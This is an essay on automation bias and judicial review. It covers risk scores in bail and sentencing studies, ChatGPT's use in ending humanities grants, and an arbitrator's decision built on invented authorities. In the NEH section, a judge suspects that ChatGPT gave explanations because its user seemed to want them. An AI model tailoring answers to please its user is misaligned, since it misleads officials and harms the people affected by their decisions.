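Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Researchers first identified it in aircraft crews, as Kazim and Tomlinson explain in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023). It can lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow a wrong recommendation. A parole board, for example, might overlook a prisoner's stroke because the software had not flagged the medical report, or refuse release because of a score calculated from another prisoner's record.

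A 2012 review of 74 papers called automation bias "a fairly robust and generic effect" across fields of research. It is more likely when people trust the system, have several tasks competing for their attention, or find the output hard to check. Having too little to do can also cause it, because people stop making an effort. A caseworker with a daily target and a score from a secret formula faces several of these conditions.

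Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for the same effect in public administration. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. Each participant imagined sitting on a school board and deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts, using a written evaluation and a number that predicted each teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number, and others that a person had.

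Participants did not follow the algorithm's number more often than the person's in any of the experiments. The civil servants in the third experiment followed the algorithm less often. The researchers linked this to a childcare benefits scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that selected claimants for scrutiny partly by nationality.

These results show that the participants did not prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but not that they gave the advice the right weight. Someone who followed every number blindly would also have treated both sources alike. Kazim and Tomlinson also suggest that automation bias may be stronger among officials who have grown used to AI and have not recently lived through a scandal about it.

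### A randomised trial in Dane County

The best evidence on real judicial decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

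The researchers chose at random the cases in which the judge saw the PSA. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, and their counts give these results:

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
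| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases even when the judge had not seen it. Seeing it raised agreement to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (plus or minus about 4). The score therefore had some influence, but much less than the 75.5% alone would suggest. A court that learns only that a parole board agreed with its software in three-quarters of cases should not conclude that the board was deferring to the software.

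The overall use of cash bail barely changed, because the increase for people the PSA rated as risky roughly offset the decrease for everyone else. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter decisions for men it rated as risky.

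The PSA did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, measured by whether people would miss court or offend if released without cash bail. Always following its recommendations would have produced more errors about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made. In particular, more people would have been given cash bail unnecessarily. The judge therefore spared some people unnecessary cash bail by sometimes disagreeing with the PSA.

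The experiment covered one county, and the judge's main choice was unusually simple. The experiment itself may also have affected how the judge responded. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a model in which an experiment's design, including which cases come with a score, partly determines how strongly judges respond to scores. A judge who sees scores in only some cases may treat them differently from one who sees them every day for ten years.

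### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

A larger effect appeared in Kentucky, where judges make bail decisions in a few minutes over the telephone. A court officer could already tell the judge whether a points-based checklist rated the person low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a state law added a recommendation against requiring money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which in practice meant saying a few words such as "flight risk" to the officer.

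In a 2018 article on the whole reform, Megan Stevenson found that bail decisions changed considerably, but releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk score. She used data on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, a period in which the method of calculating the score did not change.

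Albright compared people at low or moderate risk with people at high risk, for whom the law recommended nothing. In the first group, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. Part of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently not done before. After allowing for that, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased these decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the line between moderate and high risk. Such decisions had been rare for people near the line, so the increase was about 5 or 6 more people in every 100.

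The recommendation affected judges who already knew the risk level, so it seems to have done more than inform them about risk. Albright argues that it made the consequences of a mistake less serious for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may be angry, but the judge can share the blame with the legislature if it recommended release. By the same reasoning, a judge probably takes a greater personal risk by releasing someone against a recommendation to detain.

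Evidence from elections gives this idea some support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were accused of new crimes changed little. It is hard to see why the score would deserve more weight in those few weeks.

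The Kentucky judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, which had chosen the cutoff. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate bands, but judges had been lenient in only 32%, so the legislature clearly wanted a change of policy. It is hard to tell from Albright's data whether a judge wanted political cover or accepted that policy. The ICE figures in *Velesaca* are similarly hard to interpret because, as Albright points out, the agency changed the tool's risk predictions when it removed the release recommendation.

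The legal problem depends on who made the recommendation. A legislature may set a default for judges, and a judge who follows it does not fetter their discretion. But if a parole board's own software recommends detention and a member follows it to avoid criticism, the member has relied on an irrelevant consideration, because the member's reputation has no bearing on whether the prisoner is dangerous. A member who would follow the software whatever the prisoner said has fettered their discretion, or acted under dictation if an outside body set the recommendation.

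Risk scores can also improve decisions by protecting officials from blame. Judges who fear blame mainly for releasing people may detain too many, and a recommendation to release could correct that. In Virginia, sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced a tool whose scores could only raise the recommended range. One possible reason is that low scores made judges feel safer about being lenient.

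### Ignoring the score

Virginia's experience shows that judges can disregard much of the advice based on risk scores. In the early 2000s the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, mainly to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just on either side of the cut-off, who should have been similar apart from the recommendation. Offenders recommended for a sentence without custody were 6 percentage points less likely to be sent to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

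The score clearly influenced some decisions, yet judges kept fewer than half of the recommended offenders out of custody. The total use of custody for non-violent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that an algorithm could cut pretrial crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

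Much of the gap came from how youth was treated. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young offenders seem less to blame. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised young defendants' chance of custody by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points. In the 2024 published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

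These judges were probably acting lawfully, because the score measured risk and they also had to consider blame. Ignoring a score is unlawful when a statute requires the official to consider it, as Kentucky's did, or when the official departs without good reason from a published policy of following it.

Decision-makers often seem to use quantitative risk tools inconsistently, and Garrett and Monahan (2020) ask why in *Judging Risk*. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises the assumption that people rely on such tools uncritically, and points to how organisations influence professionals who resist them.

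After reviewing research on bail, sentencing and parole, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine* that risk tools have had at most modest effects on decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They think this should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias. They also point out that judges took shortcuts before risk scores became common. A 1975 study found that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

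That conclusion is a useful correction, but it rests on a few tools in a few American courts, and averages can hide differences between judges. If half of a court's judges ignored a score and the other half followed it blindly, the average effect would look moderate, but a defendant whose judge followed the score blindly would still not have received an independent decision. Judges also have more legal training and job security than most of the officials who use scores, and they are used to disagreeing with experts.

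### Following the score when it fits

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different pattern, which they call "selective adherence". Participants were significantly more likely to rely on the lowest prediction of a teacher's performance when that teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name than when all the teachers had traditionally Dutch names. Kazim and Tomlinson attribute this finding to the second experiment, not the later one with civil servants, so it does not show that Dutch officials behave this way at work.

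Evidence from American courts is similar. Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher bail conditions on black defendants than on similar white defendants. This was partly because judges in counties with more white residents followed the new recommendations more readily, and partly because individual judges departed from them more often for black defendants at moderate risk. Only the second cause is clearly selective adherence, although the first also left black defendants worse off.

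In Virginia, racial disparities did not measurably increase statewide, but they did in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges there were also more willing to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score.

In a 2019 experiment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores. Participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. The advice reduced the number of people wrongly rated as risky in both racial groups, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. In another laboratory study, participants changed their predictions after seeing advice in only 7% of cases. Participants in these experiments did not have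 to send anyone to prison or face an angry public, so the results are better evidence of how people read scores than of how judges decide.

Selective adherence is the hardest of these habits for a court to detect. An official who follows a score against one person and overrides it for another can justify each decision separately, since both following and overriding are lawful. The fault lies in the reason for the difference, which someone would normally have to compare many files to discover. If the reason is ethnicity, the official has relied on an irrelevant consideration and has probably discriminated unlawfully. A prejudice unrelated to ethnicity may also amount to bias.

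An official who mentions scores only when they agree with an existing view can make them look more trustworthy than they are. The official will sincerely describe the scores as corroboration, the word the trial judge used in *Loomis*.

### Who gains by overriding

Officials who depart from a score may know something important that the score leaves out, or they may be adding their own mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and details the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges. They usually used the report to decide before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

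The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained about 12% of the people whom the algorithm recommended for release, and released more than half of those it recommended for detention. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release, so that a judge would not look worse for being more lenient. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

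About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The two groups overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they used the extra information differently. The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

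These figures depend on an estimate of what detained people would have done if released. The researchers based it on the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Without that method, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges underperforming. The study measured only missed court dates and new arrests. Those measures suit this city, where judges were legally required to consider nothing else, but they would not suit sentencing.

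The study raises a problem for the law of fettering, which requires officials to stay open to exceptions but not to be good at recognising them. A judge who detains someone because of an out-of-state address has exercised discretion, but has probably made a worse decision than the algorithm would have. The study raises an equal problem for proposals to abolish overrides, because a ban would also stop the judges who use them well.

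### Officials who use language models

There is less evidence about language models, and it concerns help with reading files more than predictions about people. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with judges and court attorneys to build an assistant for cases where the defendant has not responded to a claim. The court must still check that the claim meets the legal requirements, which can mean searching many documents. The assistant recommends an answer on each requirement and supports it with quotations and tables from the case filings.

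The assistant helped most with requirements that involved a long search, where it reduced users' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. The design suits the problem, because automation bias is more likely when an output is hard to check, and a quotation is easier to check than a score from a secret formula. But an average improvement does not show how often users accepted a wrong recommendation. A quotation can also be accurate but contradicted by another passage in the file.

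In the Dane County study, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a language model making the bail decisions alone would have done worse than the judge. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so this is weak evidence of how a current one would perform. Neither study measures whether an official who reads a fluent recommendation remains willing to reach a different answer, which is what matters most for fettering.

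### Warnings and duties to explain an override

There is little direct evidence on whether written warnings help officials. The most relevant experiment that Kazim and Tomlinson discuss, reported by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in 2003, suggests that some warnings could backfire. Participants began by trusting an automated aid but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

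The experiment gives a reason to doubt that Wisconsin's cautions work as intended, although its participants were not judges and it did not involve sentencing. A judge who reads that COMPAS uses group data may feel able to allow for the problem, and so rely on the score more comfortably. A caution that gave the local error rate might work better, because the judge could see how often high scorers had not reoffended.

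A duty to explain overrides is likely to make officials follow recommendations more often, without necessarily improving their judgment. In Kentucky, judges could meet this duty with a few words, and they still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. In the mid-Atlantic city, the officers who prepared reports faced a stricter rule. They could advise against the algorithm's recommendation only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The approval rule did not necessarily cause this imbalance, since officers may have had more reason to report danger than reassuring facts. But if approved departures mostly go one way, the procedure is not correcting the tool's mistakes evenly.

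Stevenson and Doleac doubt that a reform can be achieved through a risk tool unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from it. They may be right if the aim is to change sentencing across a state. For a parole board with a legal duty to decide each case, such a penalty would bring its use of the tool closer to fettering its discretion.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that the requirement then makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt, and that if the tool causes harm, the agency and the company that supplied it can blame the official who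 approved the decision.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the tool. *Loomis* gives his argument some support, because the court's cautions allowed Wisconsin to keep using a tool that nobody had yet validated there.

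The field studies support only part of his case. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges were poor at correcting the algorithm, as he would expect. But the judge in Dane County avoided many unnecessary demands for cash bail, and judges in Virginia protected young defendants from a tool that ignored blame.

Green could reply that these arguments support testing oversight in each setting rather than assuming that it works, and that seems right. His criticism shows that a court should not treat the presence of a human decision-maker as proof that the tool is safe or that the decision was independent. It does not show that a public body may remove that person, since the statute may still require one.

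### How a court could treat automation bias

Writing in 2023, Kazim and Tomlinson thought existing grounds of judicial review could deal with automation bias, although courts had not yet applied them to it. An official who overlooks other evidence because of a score may have failed to take account of a relevant consideration. One who uses a score for a decision it was not designed to support may have considered something irrelevant or made an error of fact. Following the system without reflection could fetter the official's discretion, and relying on it without learning the facts of the case could breach the duty of inquiry.

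Only some claims need proof of automation bias. If a parole board's letter ignores the prisoner's stroke, the prisoner can rely on that omission alone, much as Mehrara did. A claim is much harder to make if a tool sorts prisoners by risk and the board refuses everyone the tool rates as high risk. A court might then have to decide whether the members relied too heavily on the rating. Officials seldom admit this, so the evidence would probably have to come from records of many decisions, which the public body may not have collected in enough detail or published.

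Public bodies can cite Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review to argue that officials often disregard scores. Kazim and Tomlinson accept that nobody can presume automation bias just because an official works alongside a computer. The Dane County figures also show why a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a score influenced officials, unless the court knows how often they would have agreed with it without seeing it.

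A better test would use the method of the Virginia study. Suppose the parole board's software labels prisoners "high risk" above a certain raw score. If the board refused parole to 40% of prisoners just below that line and 85% of those just above it, the label would probably be causing many of the refusals, because the two groups should otherwise be much alike. That alone would not make the refusals unlawful, since the board is allowed to give the label some weight. But a court would have good reason to ask the board for an explanation and for records of what its members had read.

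## Reasons written by a language model

A parole board that relies on a risk score must still explain its refusal. Anyone who reads only "the system rated you high risk" can see that something is missing. But a board member can upload the prisoner's file to a language model, ask for a refusal, and get a letter that discusses the stroke, quotes the July telephone call and rejects a ban on contact. That letter might meet every legal standard for adequate reasons, even though no board member had thought about the call.

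A board member writing the reasons for a refusal may get stuck on a sentence that the evidence does not support, but a language model will nearly always finish it. Adequate reasons are therefore weaker evidence that anyone exercised judgment when a model wrote them.

Suppose a board refuses 100 prisoners and has properly considered 90 of the cases. If members write their own letters, 81 of those 90 prisoners receive adequate reasons, and so does 1 of the 10 whose cases nobody considered. An adequate letter then reflects a considered decision in 81 of 82 cases, or about 99%. If a language model writes all 100 letters and every one is adequate, the figure falls to 90%. That is the same as the share of all cases the board properly considered, so reading a letter would give a court no further evidence that the board had considered that prisoner's case.

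### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

McMahon, a federal judge in New York, examined reasons of this kind in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a ruling of 7 May 2026. The case concerned the US government's termination of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, exhibitions and documentaries. Its chair normally awards grants after outside experts have reviewed the proposals and an advisory council has made a recommendation.

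In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For each grant awarded since January 2021, NEH staff rated the connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had created within his own office. Neither had previously worked in government or assessed humanities projects.

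Fox looked through the grants the staff had marked "not applicable" to find more to end. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a factual explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret it. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

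ChatGPT answered yes for these projects, among many others:

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts broadcast between 1958 and 1979 | It would share "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoring the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York | It would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period |
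| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | A summary of the project, followed by "#DEI" |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | It would recognise those veterans' contributions |

Each explanation looks like a reason, but Schauer thought a reason should also be applied to other cases, and most of these explanations fail that test. If sharing "valuable cultural heritage" justified ending a grant, it would justify ending most of the grants a humanities agency makes.

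McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had produced these explanations because its user seemed to want them. That is possible, but much of the problem came from the prompt, because almost any museum or archive can be said to relate "at all" to inclusion. A more capable model might not have flagged the whale skeleton, but it would still have been applying a test that Congress had not set for humanities grants.

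### Who ended the grants

Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the lists of grants to end. He then sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, without telling him where the explanations came from. On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox that projects should continue if the explanation showed no real connection with DEI, and added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

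Fox sent the termination notices from an address outside the NEH's official system. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. McDonald later testified that he "was the final decider", but could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* describes him as cancelling the grants on information from subordinates. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "simply a fig leaf" and found that DOGE had made the decisions.

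The notices did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. One version gave recipients three reasons: their grant no longer served the agency's priorities, the money was needed for the president's agenda, and the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms. Nobody had checked whether any recipient had complied. The government had produced one set of reasons for its spreadsheets and another for the recipients, without opening an application for either. People wrote the second set, so a bad template can do as much harm as a language model.

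ChatGPT's part in the result is easy to overstate. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE adopted its outputs as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants, but McMahon counted 1,057 that were ended because of a DEI label. DOGE ended the rest, which had no such label, because the Biden administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from those years survived.

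A "yes" was thus enough to end a grant, and Cavanaugh confirmed that no grant related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep. But a "no" did little to protect a grant. For many projects, ChatGPT probably supplied an explanation for a result that would have been the same without it.

### The government's defence

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to draw context from the grant descriptions. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon summed up this defence as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

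She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software. She held that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Ascher, a lawyer who writes on federal agencies' use of AI, considers this the central lesson of the case because the holding treats language models as tools and leaves responsibility with the people who use them.

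The principle is sound, and it matters beyond constitutional law. If officials could disown a model's text whenever it proved embarrassing, they would have good reason to let a model write everything. But the principle establishes only who is responsible for the text. A parole board that signs a letter written by a model is responsible for every sentence in it, even if the board did not decide the case itself.

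The recipients learned about ChatGPT only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, which it presented as the full record. None of them mentioned AI or explained how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to search again, including in DOGE's files, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* recounts. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the prompt and the answers.

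Language models can leave unusually good evidence of an official's reasoning. An official who skims a file and forms a dislike of a project may leave no trace, but Fox's prompt recorded exactly what he had asked. Ascher notes that courts in constitutional cases very rarely see such direct proof of what an official was looking for. The evidence is useful only if it is kept, and in the Chinook cases Canada's immigration department had deleted officers' working notes every day.

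Some evidence may have been lost in New York as well. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that McDonald testified he had set Signal messages to delete automatically within days, although he expected litigation. McMahon refused to penalise the government, holding that the plaintiffs had not proved that the loss harmed their case or that anyone had meant to keep evidence from them.

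### What McMahon decided

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- First Amendment: DOGE had ended grants because it thought they expressed a viewpoint the administration disliked, or because it associated them with the previous administration.
- Equal protection: DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
- Lack of statutory authority: Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants.

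ChatGPT's answers mattered most to the second ground. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases the explanation showed that a project counted as DEI solely because it concerned a particular group. Fox defended some of these answers in his testimony, agreeing that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans after the Civil War, was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." ChatGPT had also answered no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, giving its focus on veterans as the reason, although the project on Chinese American veterans had the same focus.

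The third ground resembles the rule that an agency may not hand its decisions to outsiders. The government had told the US Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McMahon quoted this against the government because DOGE had overruled the person it was supposed to advise.

The ruling was not based on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute under which American courts usually review an agency's reasons, although McMahon's preliminary order of July 2025 had relied partly on it. The plaintiffs had argued that ending grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary. By 2026, emergency orders from the US Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether district courts could hear APA claims about cancelled grants. McMahon did not decide the plaintiffs' APA claims, because winning them would not have given the plaintiffs anything more.

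She therefore did not decide whether a one-line explanation from ChatGPT can be an adequate reason, or whether an agency may use a language model to write its reasons. If Fox had written every explanation himself, the government would still have lost on all three grounds. A court applying *State Farm* would probably also have found the explanations inadequate. The NEH's statute directs it to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, and DOGE, without explaining why, had treated that quality as a reason to end a grant.

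McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices but not to pay the grants, and the NEH may still end individual grants on lawful grounds. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) had already brought a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. That appeal was due for argument in May, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

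### The arbitrator and the invented authorities

A Quebec case came closer to the question of whether anyone had decided at all. In *ARIHQ c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court quashed a private arbitrator's decision because artificial intelligence had generated significant parts of it. The arbitrator had ruled on a dispute between ARIHQ, an association of residential care operators, and the public health body Santé Québec.

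The evidence was in the decision itself, where the arbitrator had cited scholarly articles and court judgments that did not exist. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* explains that he relied on no other articles or judgments, and that the nonexistent ones were central to his legal analysis. Paul Daly, the administrative law scholar who wrote the post, sees the case as a basic problem of delegation. The parties had appointed the arbitrator, not ChatGPT, and Sheehan held that they were entitled to a decision from the person they had chosen.

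An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement and a parole board's from a statute, so the ruling does not directly govern public bodies. But its reasoning applies easily to them, because a legislature that gives a decision to "the Board" chooses a decision-maker as deliberately as two parties who pick an arbitrator.

McMahon treated ChatGPT's output as the government's own, whereas Sheehan would not accept generated text as the arbitrator's decision. The two rulings are consistent because McMahon had to decide who was responsible for text that officials had adopted, while Sheehan had to decide whether the arbitrator had done his job. Similarly, someone who signs a contract without reading it is bound by terms they have not considered.

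Sheehan accepted that decision-makers may have help with drafting. Judges have long used clerks, and tribunal members consult colleagues. But the appointed person must actually make the decision. An arbitrator who has concluded that a contract supports the association may ask a model to put that conclusion into clear French, but one who uploads both sides' arguments and asks which should win is delegating the decision to the model.

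The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose the arbitrator is inclined to favour the association but has found no legal basis for doing so, and asks a model for one. He has chosen the result, but the model supplies the legal argument, and he might have changed his mind if he had looked for an argument himself and found none. On Sheehan's test, he should at least read the authorities and satisfy himself that they support the result. Doing so would have saved the arbitrator in *ARIHQ* from his error, because he would have discovered that the authorities did not exist.

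### Errors at the margin and at the heart

Sheehan recognised that a court need not quash every decision that contains a model's mistakes. The errors in *ARIHQ* were central to the reasoning, and peripheral ones might not matter. Suppose a model drafts the parole board's letter and cites an invented case for the uncontroversial point that the board must protect the public. Without that citation, the letter still explains the refusal. If the model has instead invented the July telephone call, the board has little justification left for keeping the prisoner detained.

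This distinction works well for deciding whether the reasons support the result, but less well for deciding whether anyone made the decision. An invented case in a minor footnote does not weaken the argument, but it suggests that nobody checked the footnotes, and perhaps that nobody read the letter. A court could sensibly decline to quash a decision for a peripheral error alone, but still treat the error as a reason to ask how the board wrote the letter.

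Such questions conflict with deliberative secrecy, which protects judges and tribunal members from having to reveal how they reached a decision. The 1941 *Morgan* ruling gives American officials similar protection. Administrative Law Matters interprets *ARIHQ* as showing when a court may look behind that secrecy. If a decision cites invented authorities or shows other signs of generated text, the court may be justified in requiring the decision-maker to explain how they used AI, including what prompts they gave it.

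The prompts could quickly show what role the model played, since "Improve the wording of this conclusion" and "Who should win?" suggest very different ones. But an invented citation does not prove that the decision-maker used a model. Canadian law allows judges to copy passages from the parties' arguments into their decisions, and Daly points out that a party's lawyer may have included a false citation. In that case the decision-maker failed to check a source but may well have decided the dispute.

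More accurate models will reduce the number of wrong decisions, but they will also invent fewer cases, so a careless arbitrator who uses one is less likely to be caught through visible mistakes. The parties would still not have received a decision from the person they appointed, yet nothing in the text would give a court reason to ask for the prompts.

The problem remains even if an official says that someone has checked the text. In 2026 Canada refused Kémy Adé's application for residence. The decision contained invented job duties and came with a notice that an officer had verified the text. Comparing the duties with the application should have exposed the error. A public body can attach the same notice to every letter it sends, so a court should give the notice little weight without records showing what the officer checked the text against.

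### Whether a model can improve reasons

Daly has nevertheless become increasingly optimistic about AI in public administration. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Tribunals*, he argued that language models could help decision-makers give reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than those they could write alone. He also warned that a lazy decision-maker may use the model to make the decision. He describes *ARIHQ* as a case where this appears to have happened.

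His argument is strongest where officials write badly because they are short of time. If the visa officer in Fatemah Mehrara's case had used a model to compare the draft reasons with her study plan, the comparison might well have revealed the gap between them. The officer would then have had to answer her evidence or grant the permit. Used this way, a model would strengthen the discipline that writing reasons is meant to impose, because it would help the officer find objections to the draft instead of hiding a lack of reasons.

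The officer could undo that benefit by asking the same model to fill the gap. The model would produce a plausible sentence about why Mehrara's ties to Iran were weak, and the officer might accept it without ever having believed it. The refusal would then look better reasoned and be harder to challenge. It would also resemble *Department of Commerce*, in which the stated reason could have justified the decision but was not the official's actual reason.

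Ascher proposes a similar limit for agencies that write regulations. He thinks language models may be well suited to reviewing research, setting out competing views, finding weaknesses in draft proposals and drafting legal analysis, but he would use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output.

That condition is demanding. A board member can read a one-page letter in a minute, but checking it against a 300-page file may take nearly as long as writing it. The member must also look for omissions, and a fluent draft gives little sign of them. An assistant that links each statement to a passage in the file, like the one Worledge and colleagues tested, makes it easier to check what the letter says but helps less with finding what it omits.

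Administrative Law Matters suggests that tribunals wanting to avoid another *ARIHQ* either ban language models, if necessary by giving members computers that cannot access them, or provide an internal system that watermarks generated text. A ban is simple but gives up the improvements Daly hopes for. A watermark shows which words came from a model but not who made the decision, so it could cast suspicion on a member who decided carefully and then used a model to help with the prose.

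A better record would show the order of events. Before asking a model for a draft, a parole board member could write down the result, the main reason for it and an answer to the prisoner's best argument. A court could then compare that note with the final letter. Even a badly phrased note of four lines would be better evidence of judgment than the polished letter.

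## Laws that require a human decision or an explanation

The judge-made rules on fettering, delegation and reasons do not settle when a score becomes the decision, or how much an official must do for a decision to count as their own. Some legislatures and regulators have tried to settle these questions in written rules. Many of these rules depend on whether a person took part, so a useful test is how they apply to an official who barely takes part.

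Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends whether to keep paying each claimant under review. One officer receives 200 recommendations a day, 180 to keep paying and 20 to stop. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 144 seconds for each file. The officer signs every decision and may reject any recommendation, but approves 199 and rejects one, continuing a payment that the software recommended stopping.

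### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally have to rely on the third exception. The GDPR does not cover most criminal justice work, which has its own EU directive, so a parole board would need a separate analysis.

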